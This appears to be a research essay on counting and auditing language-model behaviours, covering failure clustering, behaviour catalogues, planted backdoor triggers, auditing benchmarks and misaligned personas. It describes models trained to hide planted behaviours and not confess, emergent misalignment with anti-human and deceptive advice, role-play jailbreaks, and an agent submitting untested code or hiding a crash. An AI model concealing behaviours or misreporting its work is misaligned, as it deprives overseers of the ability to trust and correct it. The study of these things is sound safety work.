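| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 149 | 11 | 13.55 |
| Ministral-14B | 65% | 191 | 18 | 10.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 239 | 19 | 12.58 |

As the number of failures rises across the four models, the number of clusters nearly doubles, but the clusters stay at about 11 to 14 failures each. If all four models had the same few kinds of failure, one might expect larger clusters instead. The pattern could mean that weaker models fail in more ways, or that HDBSCAN tends to divide any large collection of failures into clusters of about a dozen.

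The number of failures does not fully explain the number of clusters. When Huang and colleagues clustered Llama-3.1-8B's failures, about 241 failures on the existing benchmarks formed only four clusters, while almost the same number from the new search formed 19. In a separate comparison on four benchmarks, a Ministral model with an error rate of 57% had 16 clusters, while GPT-4o mini had only 10 despite a higher error rate of 63%.

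The 19 clusters may still reflect the search as much as the model. Part of the search generates close variants of a question, which creates dense regions of similar cases that HDBSCAN identifies as clusters. For Llama-3.1-8B, this part made up 38% to 60% of the rounds, depending on the benchmark. Some of the clusters may exist because the search generated a dozen versions of one question.

Annotators saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93% of the time, so the failures within a cluster have something recognisable in common. But half of a coherent cluster is usually coherent too, so a high score is compatible with many different counts of behaviours.

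Huang and colleagues also varied HDBSCAN's settings, including the minimum cluster size, which ranged from 3 to 15. For pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they measured how often each pair stayed together under the others. The average was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model. The number of clusters could change a good deal without lowering this average much. With a minimum of 15, a cluster of any average size in the table would be too small, and its members would have to join a larger cluster or become noise.

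A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from each model, say 200, and cluster those. If Llama-3.1-8B still had about twice as many clusters as DeepSeek-V3.2, that would be much stronger evidence that its failures are more diverse. Clustering random halves of one model's failures would show how much the number of clusters depends on sample size. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, identify a similar gap in published lists of model errors, which give the final number of categories but not how that number grew as more failures were collected. They also distinguish the categories researchers choose from the underlying failure modes, which nobody can observe directly, and note that the number of categories depends on how finely researchers divide the failures.

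### Written catalogues

People who write a catalogue can give reasons for their divisions, and others can check whether they apply them in the same way. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent catalogue for agents called Act-ONOMY, which has three levels made up of 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories. For example, the action "reasoning" contains the sub-action "inferring", which contains the leaf "infer causal relationship".

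Gao and colleagues started the catalogue with a few categories from an existing theory of language agents. They then took 565 sentences describing agent behaviour from 20 papers. A language model suggested a category for each sentence, and six co-authors accepted, renamed or rejected the suggestions. The first version had 6 actions and 53 leaves, and a later one had 11 actions and 146 leaves. The final revision merged some entries and reclassified others, leaving 10 actions and 120 leaves.

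That last revision alone could change a method's coverage figure without any new discovery. A method that had found 60 of the 146 leaves would have a count coverage of 41% before the revision, and 50% after it if all the entries that disappeared were ones it had not found. The revision also merged or removed categories with few examples, which left fewer singletons, so a Good–Turing estimate based on the revised catalogue would probably be too low.

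To test whether people can apply the categories consistently, two of the researchers independently labelled 20 sentences they had not seen before. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. It was 0.53 and 0.48 before they discussed a set of practice sentences and clarified the definitions, so some of the agreement comes from a shared understanding that a new user of the catalogue may not have.

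The 20 sentences came from papers, where authors describe what their agents do in fairly tidy terms. Records of agents at work are harder to label. Two people labelled 90 passages from such records, with a kappa of 0.81 for actions, 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for leaves. They chose the same leaf only 30% of the time. So two auditors who found the same passage would usually file it under different leaves, and a method might get credit for a leaf from one auditor but not the other.

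Language models labelled such records more consistently. In a separate sample of agent records, three models agreed with each other at 0.65 at the leaf level, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters. They agreed much less with a human, at 0.27 to 0.33 on 36 passages. The models may share labelling habits that people do not, so a leaf count based on their labels could be reproducible without matching a human reader's count.

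### Complete at the top, open at the bottom

Gao and colleagues set aside seven papers to test whether the catalogue was complete. They found no new actions in these papers, and the only new sub-actions were minor variations on existing ones. They did not expect the leaf level to be complete, and when they applied the catalogue to 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers, new leaves kept appearing while the upper two levels stayed fairly stable. A repertoire can therefore look complete at one level and open-ended at another on the same evidence.

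This is partly because the levels nest. Every leaf belongs to one action, so a description that belongs to a new action must also belong to a new leaf, but a new leaf may fall under a familiar action. The share of descriptions with an unseen action can therefore never be larger than the share with an unseen leaf. We should expect any nested catalogue to stop yielding new broad categories first, so finding no new actions is little evidence that the list of leaves is nearly complete.

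A top-level category can also group very different behaviours. "Reasoning" includes both an agent working out why a program crashes and an agent working out how to hide the crash from its user. An evaluator who has seen only the first could report full coverage of the ten actions. The catalogue was not designed to find concealment, and an auditor looking for it would need finer entries.

Some behaviours also consist of several entries in a row. In one record, an agent that had changed some code noted that it should test the change, then noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the code anyway. Gao and colleagues assign four different leaves to this episode. An overseer would want to know that the agent submitted the code without the check, but an auditor could find all four leaves separately without noticing this combination. Gao and colleagues looked in 32 further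 records for a similar pattern, in which an agent recognises a limit and then submits. They found it in 4 of 16 unsuccessful runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, which is suggestive, but the sample is very small.

Even for the top level, the test shows only that ten actions are enough to cover what researchers write about agents in papers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions may emphasise what agents are meant to do and omit details that appear only in records of the agents' work.

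### Labels that fit and labels in use

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MAP, a system for labelling recordings of people and agents using a computer. MAP has four levels. The lowest records inputs such as clicks and key presses, and the second describes what each input does in the interface. The third groups inputs into methods, such as "edit" or "search", and the top level describes the user's goal in free text. If one person adds page numbers through menus and another uses a keyboard shortcut, their actions differ at the lower levels but both count as adding page numbers at the level of methods.

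Below the goals, most labels come from fixed lists with 126 entries in total. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues applied them to three collections of recordings. Each recorded action has several fields to fill in, such as the element of the screen it affects, and a field receives the label "unknown" when none of the defined labels can be assigned. The results were:

| Collection | Fields with a defined label | Labels used at least once |
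|---|---|---|
| A11y-CUA (people and agents) | 99.2% | 118 of 126 (93.7%) |
| AgentSynth (agents) | 99.9% | 70 of 126 (55.6%) |
| AgentNet (people) | 99.8% | 71 of 126 (56.3%) |

The percentages in the middle column measure how much of the recorded behaviour the list can describe. They resemble usage-weighted coverage, because a common action counts every time it occurs. The percentages on the right measure how much of the list the recordings illustrate, counting each label once however often it occurs. The two can move in opposite directions. AgentSynth, for example, has the highest percentage in the middle column and the lowest on the right.

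Neither figure measures how much of all computer behaviour has been found. A list with a single catch-all label would score 100% on both. Deleting the eight labels that never occur in A11y-CUA would raise the share of labels used from 93.7% to 100% without adding anything new to the recordings. Adding fifty labels for rare actions would probably lower that share, while the share of fields with a defined label would stay at 99.2% or rise slightly.

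A defined label may also be wrong. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared MAP's labels with human labels on 2,342 actions and found that they agreed on average 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the field. For methods, most of the disagreement was about where one stretch of behaviour ends and the next begins. Of 136 method errors, 6.6% had the same boundaries as the human version but a different label. In the rest, MAP had moved a boundary, merged two stretches or split one. For example, if a user opens one browser, closes it, switches to another and then searches, a human might count several methods where MAP counts one search.

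A fixed rule, like the five-second rule for lions' licking, would make the number of instances reproducible, but it would not show that five seconds is the right length. A different rule would change the share of instances that each method accounts for.

### An ethogram for agents on an island

Researchers who build their list by observing behaviour, rather than from papers or interface standards, face a further problem when they use the finished list to measure variety. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed AI coding agents in a simulated world with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They gave the agents no task and left most of them there for thirty hours. The researchers watched replays and wrote an ethogram, a list of behaviours like one a biologist might make for an unfamiliar species. They then stopped changing the list and had a language model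 use it to label the transcripts.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns, staged simple sports and carried out experiments. Even with so few categories, some episodes fit more than one. One agent arranged ten blocks like bowling pins, rolled the rock at them and called this "a good chain-reaction physics test". Cloos and colleagues mention the episode as a sport, and they reserve "experiment" for cases where an agent states a hypothesis, tests it systematically and records a discovery. Under a looser definition, the episode could also count as an experiment.

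The labels also depend on what an agent writes. Sometimes an agent did nothing in the world and answered each automatic prompt to continue with a single full stop. The ethogram lists this as resting because agents often describe it in the transcripts as a deliberate break. An observer who saw only the agent's movements would record inactivity and could not tell it apart from a software fault.

To compare models, Cloos and colleagues plotted how many different activities the agents had shown over time. With a list fixed in advance, this discovery curve can never rise above the number of labels, and they note that this limits how much diversity their measure can detect. If an agent invents a new activity in its twentieth hour, the labeller has to put it under an existing label or leave it out. The curve then stays flat, as it would if the agent had stopped doing anything new.

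## Pairs of trigger and response

If each pair of trigger and response counts as one behaviour, two models can have different behaviours even when their outputs look alike. For example, one model may praise everybody, while another praises only people who mention their job. Their compliments could look the same, but a developer would have to fix different things in each model. A list of similar outputs would not show this difference, because it does not record what triggered each one.

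A property C of the input and a response R form such a pair if the model is more likely to give R when the input has C than when it lacks C and is otherwise the same. For a given prompt x,

effect of C = P(R | x with C) − P(R | x without C)

where P(R | …) is the probability that the model gives R in reply to that version of the prompt. To estimate the effect, researchers write both versions, sample many replies to each and compare how often R appears. This is a counterfactual test, because one version shows what the model would have done if the property had been missing.

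Transcripts of past conversations are a poor substitute for editing prompts and comparing the replies. Suppose a model praises the user in 60% of its replies to personal questions and 10% of its replies to coding questions, whether or not the user states a profession. If 80% of users who state a profession ask personal questions and the rest ask coding questions, they receive praise 50% of the time. If only 20% of the other users ask personal questions, they receive it 20% of the time. The transcripts then show a gap of 30 percentage points, although deleting the profession from a prompt would not change how likely the model is to praise the user. Grouping the transcripts by similarity would not reveal that the profession has no effect, and might produce a cluster of compliments to users who state one.

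It can be hard to keep the input "otherwise the same". Deleting "I'm a nurse" also makes the prompt shorter and less personal. Replacing it with "I'm a keen gardener" keeps the length and the personal tone but introduces gardening. Researchers usually need several such comparisons to tell which property matters.

### Skinner's lines of fracture

In a 1935 paper, now Chapter 34 of the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that "stimulus" and "response" each refer to a class, and that an experimenter has to find out which properties define that class. Summarizing the paper much later, he said he had argued that nobody can observe a reflex on a single occasion (*Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2019). Likewise, one compliment to one nurse is not enough to establish a pair of trigger and response.

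Skinner held that a property can define a class only after an experiment has demonstrated its "experimental reality", and he thought this ruled out a great many everyday terms for behaviour. He warned that without this rule, trouble would arise when somebody repeated an experiment with "another set of private defining properties". If one auditor counts warm thanks as flattery and another doesn't, they will report different rates for the same replies.

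Skinner also claimed that behaviour and environment break along "natural lines of fracture", so analysing behaviour does not mean dividing it arbitrarily. If the same is true of language models, researchers can discover how many pairs there are. If it isn't, they can still measure the effect of any property they choose, but they won't learn from the measurements where one pair ends and the next begins.

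Skinner's experimental test carries over to models rather well. He had to allow for changes in an animal between trials, such as fatigue and hunger, but researchers can start a model from the same state thousands of times and change one phrase in the prompt.

Another part of Skinner's method applies less well to language models. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938; B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016), he used the term operant for an instance of behaviour that occurs without any detectable stimulus to elicit it. He thought an experimenter could rarely define an operant by its form precisely enough to count instances, so its consequences had to help define it. If pressing a lever brings food, for example, presses with the left and right paw can count as one response. A deployed model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, usually don't change during a conversation, so an auditor can't use rewards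 to mark out a response this way. Rewards during training may have shaped the model's responses, but outside auditors seldom have a record of those rewards.

Operants also suggest a gap in the definition of a pair. A model that flatters everyone has no trigger for its flattery, so every comparison gives an effect near zero. An inventory of pairs needs a separate entry for behaviours that are always present.

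### Planted pairs

AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, includes "flattery" models, which always flatter the user. It also includes "contextual optimism" models, which give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and respond normally to everyone else. Grouping responses by output might put praise from both in one cluster, but they count as two behaviours because their triggers differ.

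Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. One method used only examples of successful concealment, while the other, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

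The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. Under its instructions, it would receive credit only if it named the specific behaviour and its trigger, or reported that the behaviour was always on. It was also instructed to run controls that changed one variable and to report the narrowest trigger its evidence supported. It made its final guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and at least one guess had to strongly imply the planted behaviour. An agent that reported only "this model is too positive" would probably fail on contextual optimism, even if it had seen many examples of the praise.

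Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools. The three best tools all used an auxiliary model to write up to 100 test inputs at a time:

| Technique | Alone | With an auxiliary model writing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion: the model continues raw text, outside any chat | 34.5–35.0% | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's message | 34.5–35.0% | 53.2% |
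| Prefilling: the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6% |

With ordinary chat only, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, so the techniques helped only when something else supplied the inputs. One reason is that the agent neglected them, never using text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Identifying a behaviour can depend heavily on finding its trigger. With ordinary chat, the agent rarely identified contextual optimism. In the auxiliary version of user sampling, the model wrote users' messages, and some of these invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. But the invented users probably came from the training that planted the behaviour, and a behaviour with a less concentrated origin may leave no such clue. Even among planted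 behaviours, success depended heavily on the training. For models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The success rates are averages over runs, not the share of behaviours found in at least one run. On one model with a planted bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. This adds one sixteenth of a success to the average, but a team that pooled all 16 reports would have the bias on its list.

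### Behaviours nobody planted

AuditBench counts only the one behaviour planted in each model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the original Llama model had its own quirks, which an investigator might reasonably report but get no credit for.

Training can also add behaviours that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts from their investigations for such behaviours, and found one that they could reproduce. Some models continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, and all but five of the 2,240 cases came from models trained with KTO.

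The cause was an error in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs gave the model a user's message to produce instead of an assistant's. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In a test of the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

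Until the researchers found the error, the affected models had at least two behaviours from training, although the benchmark listed one. An investigator who noticed the invented messages might not have reported them, because the instructions excluded formatting artefacts. In further checks on three retrained models, the researchers found side effects that were less systematic, including made-up facts about the model and occasional off-topic passages. The denominator of one therefore counts what the researchers meant to add, and the models may have other unlisted behaviours that the researchers missed.

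### Pairs in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for pairs that nobody planted. Their program, CHIVE, starts from prompts that mostly come from real conversations with chatbots. For its main evaluations it works as follows:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Another language model reads the replies and looks for something unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
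3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the model under study answers another 30 times, and a classifier applies the yes/no question to every reply.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. These extra tests support defining the trigger as a class, "names that suggest a range", in much the way Skinner required. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" would have shown only that something about "max" and "min" mattered.

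Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims, each stating that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims where the change fell in between. The wide gap makes it less likely that chance produces a wrong label, since with 30 replies to each version, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 13 points.

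For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues kept claims with a concrete mechanism and balanced the numbers of true and false ones, which left 1,637. Another agent then read a description of each edit, such as "remove this character from the story", and carried it out in its own way. The result replicated for 1,433 claims. Removing claims whose edits changed more than one thing left 1,294.

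The repeated edits help test whether a trigger is more than one exact wording. Small changes to a prompt can change the name of a story's heroine from "Sarah" to "Anna" for no apparent reason. This change fits the definition of a pair, but hardly anyone would want it in an inventory.

These totals don't measure how many behaviours Gemma has. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which applies CHIVE to another model, explains that the program discovers behaviours separately for each prompt instead of drawing them from a fixed list. If Gemma misreads parameter names in forty prompts, CHIVE could open forty investigations, each with its own yes/no question. To count the behaviours, somebody would have to decide which questions are about the same behaviour. The later study also uses different thresholds, a change of at least 50 points or at most 10, and only ten replies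 to each version.

CHIVE also excludes rare behaviours. If a trigger raises the rate of sabotage from zero to 1%, there is a 74% chance that 30 replies will contain no sabotage. Even if one reply did, the behaviour would fall far below the 30% minimum. Karvonen and colleagues would like to include less frequent behaviours, but this would take many more replies per edit.

### Describing both halves of a pair

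Karvonen and colleagues used their claims to test three tools that read a model's activations: sparse autoencoders; activation oracles, which answer questions about activations; and natural-language autoencoders, which describe them in words. A predicting agent saw a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, for both models under study and all three families of predicting agent.

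The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the property that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. A language model checked the output of the natural-language autoencoders and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had changed the behaviour. The tools therefore found almost all of the pairs if mentioning both halves counts as finding one, but almost none if the tool has to state the link.

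One reason may be that activations come from a single run on a single prompt, whereas a pair depends on how two prompts differ. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information for causal claims, in which case researchers would also need the model's weights or circuits. They also raise the possibility that the information is present but hard to extract with current tools.

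The same kinds of tools have done better in some audits of planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues explain that narrow training often leaves traces of a subject absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In an ordinary conversation, the trigger is usually in the prompt and looks unremarkable. In a summary of the study, they add that most of the behaviours they studied are simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviours might suit the tools better. Their result covers only tools that read activations. They did not let the predicting agent alter the model's internals, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

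### Many triggers for one response

Researchers may not know how many triggers a model has, even when they planted triggers themselves. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers trained language models to produce certain texts in response to secret triggers, with several triggers for each text. Entrants received the texts and had to recover the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entrants easily found inputs that produced the texts, but that these inputs were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences of a similar kind.

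The entrants had found unintended triggers, which are inputs that produce the response although nobody planted them. The best entrants scored nearly perfectly when any input that produced the response counted, but did no better than guessing when they had to recover the planted trigger. The organisers' list included every trigger they had planted, but not every input that would produce the responses. These were small models by today's standards, and the entrants used optimisation to search for inputs, so we can't infer much from the result about how many triggers a user would come across by accident.

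Triggers can also combine. If researchers describe prompts by n yes-or-no properties, such as whether the user states a profession or asks for advice, there are 2ⁿ possible contexts. Twenty properties give 1,048,576 contexts, and sampling each one 30 times would take over 31 million replies. Adding a twenty-first property doubles the number of contexts, even if the property has no effect on the model's replies. The share of contexts tested therefore depends on how many properties the researchers list.

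There are even more possible triggers than contexts. A trigger can require each property to be present, require it to be absent or leave it unspecified, which gives 3ⁿ − 1 possibilities, or about 3.5 billion for twenty properties. Researchers can make the search manageable by assuming that no trigger involves more than two properties, which leaves 40 triggers with one property and 760 with two. This assumption may be reasonable for most everyday behaviour, but a search based on it could miss a trigger that requires three properties.

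Combinations also make it unclear what "the effect" of a property is. Suppose a model praises the user in 70% of replies when the user states a profession and asks for advice, and in 10% of replies otherwise. Stating a profession then raises the rate of praise by 60 percentage points when the prompt asks for advice, and has no effect on other prompts. If a fifth of prompts ask for advice, the average effect is 12 points. By CHIVE's thresholds, the claim that stating a profession leads to praise would be true for a prompt that asks for advice, but false if researchers averaged over all prompts.

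CHIVE's filters exclude some of these cases. Karvonen and colleagues reject some explanations as too vague, such as one that a model always picks a certain name for a character when a story contains three particular elements. They also remove edits that change several factors together. The remaining claims are easier to interpret, but the final set may underrepresent triggers that work only in combination.

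### How wide is a trigger?

Suppose a user says she is a surgeon, and the model praises her. The trigger could be "states a profession", "states a medical profession" or "says they are a surgeon". Deleting the word "surgeon" removes all three possible triggers, so a drop in praise supports all three descriptions equally.

Suppose the thirty professions in the earlier example fall into five fields of six each. An auditor who has tested only surgeons gets these results:

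| Trigger | Pairs on the list | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| States a profession | 1 | 100% |
| States a profession in a given field, such as medicine | 5 | 20% |
| Names a particular profession, such as surgeon | 30 | 3% |

The first two rows use the lenient criterion. The three lists also overlap, since a compliment to a surgeon belongs on all of them. Combining all 36 entries into one list therefore doesn't produce a partition, and it counts the same compliments three times.

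AuditBench's rule of reporting the narrowest trigger that the evidence supports does not settle how broad a trigger should be, because the evidence depends on how much the auditor tests. An auditor with time to test only surgeons should report "surgeon", while one who tests all thirty professions may conclude that any profession triggers the response. If thirty auditors each test a different profession, their combined list could have thirty pairs, where an auditor who tested them all might list one.

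Further tests can sometimes show where to draw the line. Suppose two models praise users at these rates:

| The user is | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a surgeon | 90% | 90% |
| a nurse | 88% | 70% |
| a teacher | 12% | 50% |
| a plumber | 11% | 30% |
| someone who states no profession | 10% | 10% |

Model 1 has the kind of break that Skinner expected, with surgeons and nurses on one side and teachers, plumbers and people who state no profession on the other. Treatment is nearly the same within each group, so "states a medical profession" describes the trigger well, though testing dentists could change that. Model 2 has no such break. Compared with stating no profession, the four professions have effects of 80, 60, 40 and 20 points. Two of them count as triggers if the minimum effect is 50 points, three if it is 30, and all four if it is 15.

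## Personas

An auditor who lists trigger-response pairs may end up adding a pair for every profession tested, even if many of the pairs come from one ingratiating persona. A single entry for that persona could replace all of those pairs.

The more exceptions a persona has, the less it shortens the list. Suppose further training changes a model's replies in 40 of 100 test situations. The description "cartoon villain" predicts 36 of the changes, misses four, and predicts two that did not happen. An auditor can replace the 40 entries with seven, one for the persona and six for the exceptions. If the description had predicted only ten of the changes, with the same two false alarms, the list would still need 33 entries.

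*A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines latent personas as collections of correlated propensities, so counting personas makes sense only if a model's responses change together. The best-known evidence that they do comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model on one narrow behaviour and many of its other behaviours changed too.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. The model then expressed anti-human views, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Betley discovered the effect by chance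 when he asked a model he had trained on insecure code about its alignment, and it claimed to be misaligned.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model Betley's eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment:

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
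|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered the score in every case, but secure code also lowered it for the two Qwen models. For Qwen3, the drop after secure code was about a third of the drop after insecure code. Other replications have found weaker effects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and Dickson found rates well under 1%.

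Training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers had this effect, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

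Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation. A language model first learns to predict text by and about many people and fictional characters, so it learns to simulate them. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users. Training the model to answer input x with output y makes the Assistant more like a character who would say y in reply to x. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, but supplying flawed code on request is just helpful. Models trained on the same insecure code with prompts that ask for it do not become broadly misaligned.

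### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, they compared each latent's average activity before and after training the model on wrong answers. They selected 1,000 latents whose activity had risen and tested each by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations as it writes. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

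The most effective latent, which they call "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models, where steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

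Wang and colleagues list ten latents, but it is unclear how many personas these represent. The number ten depends on where they stopped filtering. They label three of the ten "sarcastic persona" latents, and the directions of these three are more similar than those of random latents but not identical. Steering with the "toxic persona" latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. Models trained on different sets of wrong answers misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the effect of any single latent. An inventory could reasonably list one misaligned persona, two (toxic and sarcastic), or ten.

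The criterion for having found a behaviour matters for personas too. The toxic latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared in replies when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A method that reads activations could therefore be counted as finding the persona before it has visibly changed any reply on that test.

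Researchers can also look for a chosen trait directly. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that their method needs only a description of the trait in words. The model answers questions under prompts that encourage the trait and under prompts that suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

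persona vector = average with the trait − average without the trait

If activations consisted of just two numbers, and averaged (3, 5) with flattery and (1, 4) without it, the vector for flattery would be the difference, (2, 1). Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and four more in supplementary work. That total depends on how many traits the researchers chose to describe. According to Marks and colleagues, the vector for evil breaks down into finer features, such as insults and conspiracy theories.

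### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole range of characters. With help from a language model, they listed 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". They had three open models play each role under five prompts and answer the same 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model played it well enough. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differ most.

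Four components explained 70% of the variance among the role averages in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main component had helpful professionals such as consultants and reviewers at one end and figures such as bards and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the default Assistant's average minus the average of the other roles, which gives nearly the same direction as the main component.

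A model's position along the axis affects its behaviour. Some users try to get harmful answers by telling a model to play a character who would give them. When Lu and colleagues stopped activations from moving too far from the Assistant's end, harmful answers to such prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. Models also moved away from the Assistant's end without such prompts, in conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature. In coding conversations, they mostly stayed near that end.

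### When are two personas distinct?

If personas are counted by name, the total depends on which names researchers list. Adding "cherub" to a list that already includes "angel" raises the count without changing the model. Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles but calculated between 377 and 463 averages, depending on the model, because they often separated replies that fully adopted a role from those in which the model still called itself an AI. The same name can also cover different behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from personas with stable values. They cite work in which an Assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, whereas a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not.

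Another rule is to count separate directions in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two personas aligned if the overlap between their directions is positive, orthogonal if it is zero and contradictory if it is negative. These categories do not determine how different two directions must be to count as two personas.

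Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained one copy of a Qwen model on bad medical advice and another on the same advice rewritten as computer code. The two copies' misalignment directions had an average similarity of 0.46. The direction from a third copy, trained to express unpopular tastes in matters such as music, had a similarity of 0.80 with the one from the medical copy. If the cut-off for "same persona" is 0.7, bad medical advice and unpopular tastes produce the same persona, while the advice written as code produces another. If the cut-off is 0.4, both versions of the advice produce the same persona.

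Directions can also be combined, so even a clear set of directions doesn't determine the number of characters. *PERSONA* (2026) combined a vector for "inventive" with one for "nervous". The vectors produced scores of 88.4 and 45.6 for their respective traits when used alone, and 87.9 and 44.8 when used together. Their side effects also added up. The score for "careless" started at 2.8 and rose by 0.7 with "inventive" alone and by 7.7 with "nervous" alone. With both, it rose by exactly the sum of those increases, to 11.2.

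If v₁ and v₂ are two such vectors, then

a × v₁ + b × v₂

is a blend for any strengths a and b. Two vectors that point in different directions span a two-dimensional space with infinitely many blends. We could divide each strength into 11 levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Two directions would then give 121 characters, and Gemma's four components would give 11⁴, or 14,641. With steps of five there would be 21 levels and 194,481 characters. The number of dimensions is less arbitrary, though it still depends on the list of roles and on the decision to stop at 70% of the variance.

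There might still be a natural way to count characters if models settle in only a few parts of the space. Beckmann and Butlin propose that there are "basins of attraction", regions that a model tends to enter and is hard to move out of. They suggest the Assistant, an evil persona, and a mystical persona that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted the mystical persona and edited the stored activations from its earlier replies. The model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit, and with "language model" in all ten afterwards. Earlier replies therefore help to sustain a persona.

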